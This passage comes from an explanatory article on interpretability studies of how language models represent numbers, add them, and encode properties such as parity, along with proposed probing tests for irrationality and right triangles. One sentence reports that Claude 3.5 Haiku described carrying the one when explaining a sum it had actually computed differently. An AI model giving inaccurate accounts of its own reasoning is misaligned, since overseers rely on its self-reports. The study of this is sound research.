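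Overall, though, Kvinge and colleagues call their results mixed, because the representations "tended to be local in nature and lack robustness". The mathematical plane has no edges, but a map that is accurate in only one region could come from many examples in that region, without any general rule for placing a pair of numbers. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), an article from Kvinge's employer, the US laboratory PNNL, Kvinge adds that a model might have learned that 3 + 7 equals 7 + 3 and still not use the fact to answer a question. A model can also memorise a great many solutions, so it has less need than a person to find a simple rule.

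Results from networks trained on a single operation are similarly mixed. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks trained only to predict the result of a group operation. It found hints of commutativity in the networks for modular arithmetic, which works with remainders. Linear classifiers could also pick out the members of certain subgroups (smaller groups inside the group), although the training data never labelled them. Some subgroups correspond to divisibility. For example, the multiples of 3 (0, 3, 6 and 9) form a subgroup of the remainders modulo 12 under addition. But the researchers could not extract the identity element, which is 0 in this example.

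*Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, reports that GPT-2 learned both commutativity and the identity for the remainders modulo 5. The two results may be compatible, since a network can answer correctly whenever one input is 0 without having a readable marker for the special role of 0.

### Parity, primality and size

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how a model's representation of a number changes with the task. They wrote sentences about the numbers 1 to 9 for tasks such as counting objects, comparing two numbers, adding, and naming the next number. They recorded the activation at the number in four models, including Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training on mathematics.

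The nine numbers had much the same arrangement in every task. Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled the points from one task to fit the points from another, and the remaining mismatch averaged 0.010. When they shuffled which number each point represented, the mismatch was between 0.077 and 0.273.

The tasks nevertheless used mostly different directions. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of one task typically captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Two tasks can still share an arrangement when their directions differ. For example, if one task places 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and another places them at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), the points vary along perpendicular directions, but a quarter turn takes one set onto the other. When Hu and colleagues searched for combinations of directions that matched across two tasks, the correlations were typically 0.80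 to 0.90, though lower for the tasks about parity and primality. Some correlation would appear by chance with so few sentences per task, and they give no shuffled baseline for this measure, so the rigid fit is the better evidence that the tasks share an arrangement.

Hu and colleagues also compared the size direction with a parity direction, computed as the difference between the mean activations for odd and even numbers. The two were 88.8° apart. The corresponding direction for primes and composites was 68.8° from the size direction. They conclude that the model encodes parity independently of size, and that primality is partly coupled with size because composites become more common among larger numbers.

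The choice of numbers could explain much of this difference. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so subtracting one mean activation from the other cancels any part that grows in proportion to the number's size. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25 and the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so the size component remains in the primality direction. Parity may also contribute to that direction, since the rule "odd numbers are prime" correctly classifies all of these eight numbers except 2 and 9.

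The wording is a bigger problem. One of the parity sentences is "The set of odd numbers includes three", where the category comes before the number. If the other sentences follow this pattern, the model always processed "odd" before an odd number and "even" before an even one. The parity direction might then encode the earlier word rather than the number's parity. Testing false sentences, such as "The set of even numbers includes three", would distinguish the two explanations. Hu and colleagues did not change any activations either, so their results don't show that the model uses parity to answer questions.

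Errors provide a different kind of evidence about primality. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the whole numbers in order, with each number replaced by a code for the shape of its prime factorisation. The network appears to confuse primes with other square-free numbers, meaning numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1. All primes are square-free, but so are some composite numbers, such as 6 and 30. These errors suggest that the network learned to recognise square-free numbers better than it learned to recognise primes.

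### The nearest evidence on the two examples

A limited search found no study that reads or changes a model's activations to test for irrationality or the Pythagorean relation. Gangloff's bank of concepts includes "right triangle", but the membership tests cover only algebra, graphs and topology, so none involves deciding whether a particular triangle has a right angle. On behaviour, *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, answered one question about rational and irrational numbers correctly and a similar one wrongly. The paper concludes that GPT-4 did not really understand the concept, but one right and one wrong answer are compatible with almost any internal representation.

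Much of the research on how models represent numbers concerns size, which can't show whether they represent irrationality. Every interval on the number line, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers, so knowing a number to any fixed precision doesn't determine whether it is rational. Probes for size are also coarse. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on addition problems, and at every layer fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of the true number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found a median error of 19% for numbers in scientific papers. By comparison, π and the rational number 22/7 differ by only 0.04%. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) examined individual digits instead of size, but only for natural numbers, all of which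 are rational.

Zhu and colleagues also show why a successful probe would not be enough to show that a model uses the information the probe finds. They could read the value of an input with a probe at any later token, but patching most of the tokens that were not part of a number had almost no effect on the sum.

For the Pythagorean relation, the closest result is about differences between numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trained linear probes on 4,500 number sequences to read the difference the model must add to get the next term. The probes did well on 500 new sequences at every layer, with probes trained on shuffled labels as a control. This is evidence that a model can represent a quantity that depends on two numbers together, though the Pythagorean relation involves three.

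A sparse autoencoder could in principle find a concept that the researcher did not choose in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. In the version that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, it first turns an activation x into a list of strengths, f, and then uses f to compute an approximation x̂ of the activation:

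f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both differences between x and x̂ and lists f with many active entries. The list f has far more entries than x. Each entry of f, called a feature, has its own direction, a column of W_dec. *Position* (2025) explains this design by noting that a whole dataset may cover many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

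Researchers then describe each feature in words. The search found no feature for irrationality or the Pythagorean relation. Such a label would not settle the question, because a feature labelled "irrational numbers" might be just as active on expressions such as √9, which looks irrational but equals 3.

### A proposed test for irrationality

The remaining tests are proposals, not published experiments. The simplest contrast is between √2 and √4, which both have a radical sign although only √2 is irrational. But a model will have been trained on many instances of "√4 = 2". A less familiar pair is √1764 and √1864. The first equals 42, while 1864 lies between 43² and 44², so its root is irrational. Both numbers end in 64, so a model can't use the last two digits to tell which is a perfect square.

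A probe that separates many such pairs might only be detecting perfect squares, so the test also needs other kinds of numbers. π and 22/7 are too close in value to separate by a coarse estimate of size, but a probe could still use the cues that π is famously irrational and 22/7 is written as a fraction. Other examples can reverse these cues. π/7 looks like a fraction but is irrational, and 3π/(2π) contains π but equals 3/2.

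Descriptions in words can avoid the symbols. The ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is π, while the ratio of a regular hexagon's perimeter to its longest diagonal is 3. The decimal 0.101010… equals 10/99, but 0.1010010001…, in which the runs of zeros keep growing, is irrational. The researcher would train the probe on roots and test it on these ratios and decimals, with word statistics as a baseline.

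The probe should read the activation before the prompt mentions rationality, so that it can't detect the word. But a model might compute whether a number is rational only when the question requires it, so a second probe should read the activation at the end of the question.

Patching would then test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a prompt defines x as √1764, and the researcher replaces only the activation's component along the probe's direction with its value for √1864. If the model uses this component to represent whether x is rational, its answer to "Is x + 1/3 rational?" should change from yes to no. Its answer to "Is x² rational?" should remain yes, because the square of either root is a whole number. If the patch only moved the activation towards the topic of irrational numbers, both answers would tend to shift towards no.

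None of this would show that "irrational" is built from "rational" and a negation. To test that, one could fit a transformation from statements such as "x is even" or "x is finite" to their negations. If the same transformation also turned "x is a ratio of integers" into its negation, the model would have a reusable part for "not".

### A proposed test for the Pythagorean relation

A model could distinguish the right triangle with sides (5, 12, 13) from the non-right triangle with sides (5, 12, 14) without comparing squares. *Computing Pythagorean Triples* (2021) lists 18 whole-number triples that satisfy a² + b² = c², and in 12 of them the two longest sides are consecutive, like 12 and 13. A model could also check whether the sum of the sides is even. It must be even in any such triple, because a number and its square are either both even or both odd, but 5 + 12 + 14 is 31.

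The near miss (5, 13, 14) removes both clues. Its two longest sides are consecutive and its sum, 32, is even, but it is not right-angled because 5² + 13² = 194 and 14² = 196. A model may also have memorised (5, 12, 13). Multiplying each side by 17 gives (85, 204, 221), which is still right-angled but less likely to appear in training data. A matching near miss is (85, 204, 223), which also has an even sum.

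One way to test whether a model distinguishes the hypotenuse from the legs is to ask for the length of AB in a right triangle ABC with BC = 12 and AC = 5. If the right angle is at C, AB is the hypotenuse and its length is 13. If the right angle is at A, BC is the hypotenuse and AB is √(144 − 25) = √119, or about 10.9. The two prompts differ by only one letter. A model that merely associates 5 and 12 with 13 would answer 13 both times.

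The researcher could average the difference in activations between such prompts over many triangles and labellings, then add it to the activations for a new problem with BC = 17, AC = 8 and a right angle at C. The correct length of AB is √353, or about 18.8. If the added vector switches the hypotenuse from AB to BC, the model should answer 15, since 17² − 8² = 15².

The converse of the Pythagorean theorem needs its own test. *Computing Pythagorean Triples* derives it by constructing a right triangle with legs a and b. By the theorem, its hypotenuse equals c, so it has the same three sides as the original triangle and therefore the same angles. The statements "the angle is right, so the squares add up" and "the squares add up, so the angle is right" contain the same words. To identify which clause is the premise, a probe could be trained on other theorems, including some with false converses,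 such as "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even". Half of the examples should use "because", which puts the premise second, so that clause order alone isn't enough to identify the premise.

### Predictions

A model might do well on these tests because it represents the structure, because it has stored many individual facts, or because familiar words happen to point to the right answer. The explanations predict different results:

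| Test | Word associations | Stored facts | Structured representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| √1764 and √1864 | Near chance | Correct only for familiar roots | Correct for new roots |
| Probe trained on roots, tested on π/7 and the hexagon ratio | Misled by the fraction bar and the word "ratio" | Correct only for well-known numbers | Correct for both |
| Patch the status of x | Both answers shift towards no | No consistent change | Only the answer about x + 1/3 changes |
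| (85, 204, 221) and (85, 204, 223) | Near chance | Correct only for familiar triples | Correct for new triples |
| Move the right angle from C to A | 13 both times | 13, then unreliable | 13, then √119 |
| Theorem and converse | Follows word order | Correct for familiar theorems | Finds the premise in new theorems |

The patching results would be the strongest evidence, because a capable model could pass the tests on new roots and triples by calculation, for instance by working out that 42² = 1764 or comparing the squares of three sides. Passing would rule out recall, but would not show that the model has a reusable representation of irrationality or of the hypotenuse.

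On Smolensky's view, the results should mostly match the last column, with more errors on unusual descriptions and large numbers.

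## How models represent numbers and add them

Researchers have described how models add in more detail than any other mathematical ability. Addition is easy to study because every sum has one exact answer and researchers can generate thousands of sums. Llama 3 and many other models receive each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so nothing in the input shows that 37 ends in 7 or comes just before 38. The model has to learn both facts from how people use numbers in text.

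### Numbers on a helix

Since probes recover a number's size only roughly, size alone would be a poor basis for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for more structure in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. GPT-J's activations for single numbers had a part that grew steadily with the number and parts that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. They then approximated the activation for a number a as

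h(a) = C B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine numbers: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a point on a circle, and the point goes round once every T numbers. For example, 7, 17 and 37 share one position on the circle with period 10. The matrix C has nine columns, one for each entry of B(a), and each column is a direction in the space of activations. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles round as it moves along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several periods a generalised helix.

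On such a code, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 37 + 45, the angles are:

| Period | 37 | 45 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | the last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | 82 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to identify a number's last two digits if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error turns 82 into 81 or 83. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and 180° apart on the one with period 2, so these circles help rule out 81 and 83. None of the circles can distinguish 37 from 137, because 100 is a multiple of every period, but the linear term can.

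GPT-J would add poorly if it represented numbers only as positions along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to its activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

Adding angles this way is called the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 in a small network trained only on addition modulo 113. The algorithm requires more than adding the two activations, because the cosine of a sum of angles involves products: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use identities like this one, but they could not isolate the step where the models apply them.

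### Whether the model uses the helix

To test whether GPT-J relies on this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the one the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 rise from patching in the model's own activation for the right number. Using the nine directions of greatest variation instead raised it by 6.13, and using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09.

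The formula cannot fit just anything. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting it, the resulting helix had no effect on the answer. When they fitted it to 80% of the numbers, it still worked on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. The helix therefore meets the last of the five tests, which requires that the representation affect the output.

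The helix explains other tasks less well. It had 95% of the effect of the real activation when the model subtracted 23, but only about two thirds when it multiplied by 1.5 or solved x − a = 0 for x. On those last two tasks, the directions of greatest variation did better than the helix, so GPT-J's activations contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the sum across its 28 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

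The model's mistakes are consistent with this representation. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. These answers have the right last digit, and so the right position on every circle except the largest. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final stage, where the neurons that promote an answer also promote the numbers 10 above and below it. A failure to carry does not seem to explain the low answers, because they were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

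Their account is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three at addition. Llama represents the two inputs as helices, but a helix for the sum explains less of its behaviour than it does for the other models. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps alongside others.

### Digit circles and the same pattern in other models

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* also starts from errors. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, but Llama 3 8B is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, which are closer. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

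Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit to place it on a circle with ten positions. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Similar probes for digits in other bases rarely exceeded 20%, except in base 5, where they reached about 70%. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle recovered it less than 1% of the time. Llama's result is more surprising because Mistral, unlike Llama, receives each digit as its own token.

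The circle for the last digit is the same as the helix's circle with period 10. The circle for the tens digit differs slightly from the helix's circle with period 100. Numbers such as 30 and 39 share a position on the tens-digit circle, but on the period-100 circle 39 is nearly a full step further round than 30. A probe could still read one circle approximately from the other, so the two descriptions may be of the same code.

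Levy and Geva then changed one digit at a time while Llama answered questions such as "375+0=". Turning a digit's circle by 180° should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, so turning the circle for the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. Llama gave the exact intended number 10% to 15% of the time and a close one about half the time, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar change along a line for size gave the intended number in fewer than 1% of cases. An experimenter can therefore change digits separately, but usually not precisely.

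The circles also appear in many other models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) examined number embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. In most models, a probe built from sines and cosines almost perfectly identified numbers that were not in its training data. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the strongest frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models from three families. The top 63 were the same in all eight. The number 63 was chosen because it was the largest that gave perfect agreement, which makes the result look stronger than it is, but the frequencies for unrelated word pieces agreed much less.

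OLMo 2 32B is the one clear exception. Its number embeddings show little sign of waves, yet Kadlčík and colleagues found that it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. The later comparison left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't cover this one. OLMo 2 32B may form circles in later layers, but it can evidently add well without them in its embeddings.

A shared set of frequencies is also weaker evidence that systems represent arithmetic than it may seem. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a plain count of how often each number appears in a body of text. Such a count does not represent arithmetic, and its peaks presumably arise because people write round numbers more often than others.

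Fu and colleagues explain why a strong peak at some period does not guarantee that a number's remainder can be read from its embedding. If even numbers average 1 along some direction and odd numbers average −1, the difference creates a peak at period 2. But if individual numbers of both kinds are spread from −100 to 100, a number's position along that direction is almost no help in telling whether it is even. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a larger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance.

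They also retrained the transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The transformer must therefore have learned the remainders from the contexts in which numbers occur, not only from how often they occur. Remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9 were near chance even in the original model. In a separate experiment, networks that learned addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. Which circles form thus depends on the base in which numbers are written.

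### One addition mechanism for sums, weekdays and months

Llama 3.1 8B uses its code for numbers even in questions that aren't written as sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested it on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that models place the months on a circle of twelve, but Llama doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

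The evidence comes from patching. For each task, Feucht and colleagues searched for a small set of directions, 8 to 16 out of 4,096, that carried one item of information, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, copying the model's activity along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make it answer December, two months after October. In the three calendar and clock tasks, they could replace the starting point or the number of steps with 93% to 99% success just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after these neurons, they could replace the result instead. In ordinary addition, the result was also present at this point.

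They then patched from one task to another. Replacing Llama's internal result for a question about months with its result for "6+8=" made it answer February. Such patches worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without patching. In the opposite direction, patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made Llama answer 14. Patches from questions about months into sums worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too large as successes, and never made the name of a month more likely.

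The patches also distinguish 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, so the activation at this stage contains the sum but not yet the month. Llama often gets the month wrong when the sum exceeds 12, even though patching shows that it frequently computes the right sum. A model that just rotated around a circle of months would have no more trouble passing December than any other month.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of that layer's work on all four tasks. Feucht and colleagues switched them off, and then switched off all the other neurons in the layer instead:

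| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons off | Only these 28 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The period-5 group adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, the period-10 group gets a last digit of 4, and the other groups work the same way. Goodfire suggests that training favours this kind of sharing because a model has a limited number of parameters.

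This reuse is better evidence of something like an object than the helix's shape is. If Llama had merely associated "six months after August" with "February", the activation would not be expected to produce 14 inside a sum, because the question and the sum have no numerals or month names in common. Yet later layers use the same intermediate value from either source in the way the current task requires. The value behaves like a variable in a program, which keeps its meaning wherever it came from. This is also a case of recombination, the fourth of the five tests, because a sum produced in one setting works in another.

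The account has gaps. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers with circles they had found on ordinary sums, but only after making the circles ten times larger than normal. The weekday results are also inconsistent, since patching works best if Monday counts as 5, while steering works best if Saturday counts as 0 and Monday as 2. They studied only one model, so others may not reuse their addition mechanism in this way.

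### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a rival account based on individual neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and conclude that the models combine many simple rules rather than following a general algorithm or memorising each answer. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

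A model can answer "226 − 68 =" by combining several rules, none of which gives 158 on its own. If one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers and a third favours numbers that end in 8, then all three favour 158, 168 and 178. A few more rules can distinguish 158 from the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

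"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's arithmetic performance. In the later half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. An automatic procedure compared each neuron's activity with a list of possible rules and matched 91% of these neurons to at least one. The researchers wrote the list after looking at the neurons, so the high match rate partly reflects their choice of rules. The procedure also counted an overlap of only 60% as a match.

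Ablation, or switching neurons off, provides firmer evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also switched off a different set of neurons for each problem, chosen only from the rules that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero from the earliest stage of training at which the model could do arithmetic well.

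*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59, and its account has elements of both structured objects and distributed associations. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of more interpretable features and followed how these features influenced one another. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Neither path is sufficient alone, but together they give 95, the only number near the estimate that ends in 5.

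The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" resembles an entry in a memorised table, which fits the heuristic account. But it was also active in text not written as a sum, for example where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Like Llama's 28 neurons, it is used in several tasks. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the process that Lindsey and colleagues had traced.

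### Different algorithms behind the same answers

Experiments on much smaller networks had already shown that correct sums can come from different calculations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition. Some learned the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. Others also placed the numbers on circles but averaged the two points.

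A network can add two numbers placed on a circle by working out which line through the centre their midpoint is on, a method Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 1 and 5, and both pairs add up to 6. The pair 8 and 10 adds up to 18, which is also 6 on the clock, but its midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. All three midpoints are therefore on the same line through the centre, and each such line corresponds to one answer. The method has trouble with pairs such as 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre itself, where all the lines meet, so a network has to combine several circles.

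Modest changes to a network's design could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used several at once. Finding that the numbers lay on a circle was not enough to tell which algorithm a network used. Kantamneni and Tegmark draw the same conclusion about large models, where the Clock may be one of several methods.

### A structured object or a geometry that heuristics read

The helix and the bag of heuristics are largely compatible, because the helix describes how a model stores a number and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with it. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 8 could be reading one part of the circle with period 10. One that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be reading the linear term and part of the circle with period 100. Both groups of researchers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they may have described some of the same neurons.

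In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, neurons that individually look like heuristics seem to combine to form circular representations. Of 28 neurons in this layer, one is active when an even number is added to another even number, and a second when an even number is added to an odd one. Neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and their contributions add up to a point at roughly the right angle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for even and odd, Llama's predictions spread to the neighbouring numbers, as expected if the circle with period 2 rules out neighbours.

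The accounts disagree about how regular the whole calculation is. If the helix fully explained it, a formula with a few terms should predict each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested such a formula on the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and it preserved about 75% of the performance that the real neurons gave. The shortfall may come from rules that do not fit any circle, or the formula may be too simple. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to obtain complete accounts of a model's mechanisms.

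A number on a helix is a structured object in the limited sense that it has parts, an experimenter can change some of them separately, and later layers use the result. But it is unclear whether these parts are roles with interchangeable fillers. In 77, the same digit fills both the tens place and the units place. Levy and Geva found that the circles for different digit places are at right angles, which keeps the places separate, but they did not test whether anything connects a 7 in one place with a 7 in the other. If nothing does, the model has a separate code for each pairing of digit and place, like the features for "3 as numerator" and "3 as denominator" that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected.

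Addition is also a poor test of whether a model represents roles in a relation, because the order of the inputs makes no difference. Six months after August and eight months after June are both February. Subtraction would be more informative, because a model that computes 14 − 6 and 6 − 14 has to keep track of which number it is subtracting. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?", and Kantamneni and Tegmark always subtracted 23. Nikankin and colleagues studied subtraction with two varying numbers and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for no other. Sharing between sums and months therefore doesn't imply sharing between addition and subtraction. Patching the two numbers in a subtraction into each other's places and checking whether the answer changes sign would show whether the model represents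 their roles separately from their values.

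## Whether a shape found by a probe belongs to the concept

Researchers who find a circle or helix usually look for one quantity at a time, such as the last digit of an answer. But the quantities in a calculation depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the answer ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. A probe could therefore detect the final 1 in activations that represent only the intermediate product 21.

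*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, by Anshul Kumar and colleagues (2026), separates four claims that are easy to run together when someone says that a model represents a concept:

1. A probe can decode the concept, because the activations differ systematically with its value.
2. The activations form a particular shape, such as a circle.
3. The shape is the concept's own and not inherited from a related concept.
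4. The model's output depends on the shape.

### Earlier warnings about probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's success reflects the model or only what the probe has learned. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so it could have succeeded largely by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its success is better evidence about ELMo.

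*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies a word already determines that word's label, just as one that identifies the product 21 determines its last digit, 1.

In arithmetic, a flexible probe might do the calculation itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B to read the first digit of a sum. The best were more than 90% accurate in the last layers, although the model answered half of the problems wrongly. To check whether the probes were adding, the researchers trained others to read the digits of the two inputs at layer 5. These were 88% to 100% accurate, so a probe that could add should have found the sum at that layer too, but probes for the sum did well only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues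 suggest that the probes refine partial information about the answer.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical information from BERT, another early model. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing the most common label. Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Probes could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a phrase began at a given word, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at 94%.

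### Four tests on one multiplication

Kumar and colleagues studied GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They used 10,000 additions and 3,023 multiplications of numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the problems that each model answered correctly. They read the activations in five layers at the final "=" token, just before the answer.

The 108 concepts include digits, carries, partial products such as 3 × 7, and properties such as parity. A cell is one concept in one model at one layer, with the activations in one of three forms: unchanged, without the direction that promotes the answer token, or rescaled to the same length. This gives 4,860 cells.

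To test whether a concept can be decoded, the researchers group the problems by the concept's value. The last digit of the answer, for example, gives ten groups, and 23 × 17 = 391 belongs to the group for 1. They average the activations in each group and look for directions along which the averages differ. A direction counts if the averages vary along it more than they do in 99% of 1,000 trials with shuffled values. One such direction is enough to make a concept decodable, which is a much weaker requirement than accurate predictions on new problems. The directions that pass together form the probe subspace.

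Within this subspace, the researchers compare six named shapes with a baseline, a smooth curve with no repeating part. A circle with period 10 is one candidate for the last digit. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, and a torus combines two circles with different periods.

A flexible shape can nearly always fit more closely than a simple one, so closeness of fit would be an unfair measure. The researchers instead use the evidence Z, which is the probability of the activations averaged over all the ways of orienting and scaling the shape. A flexible shape spreads its probability over more arrangements of points, so it wins only if the activations need the extra flexibility. The gap in a shape's favour is

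g = log Z_shape − log Z_baseline.

The researchers select a shape if g is at least 5, meaning the activations are at least about 150 times as probable under the shape as under the baseline. For concepts with six or fewer values, g must be at least 10.

**Ownership.** The next step removes related concepts, which the researchers listed before the experiments. For the last digit of a product, these include the two inputs, their last digits, the units product (21 in the example) and the carry (2). The researchers project the probe subspaces of these concepts out of the activations, which sets the reading along each of their directions to zero, and fit the shapes again. With g⊥ as the new gap, they compute

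Δ = g − g⊥.

If Δ is negative, the shape's advantage over the baseline has grown, and the shape is owned. Otherwise it is inherited.

To see how a shape could survive, suppose the only digits are 0 and 1 and an activation lists the two digits to be added. A probe can read their sum, but removing the digits leaves nothing. Now suppose the activation also contains a third number, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. This number averages one half whichever value the first digit has, and likewise for the second, so it doesn't help to separate the values of either digit and it survives their removal. The second activation therefore represents something about the sum in addition to listing the digits.

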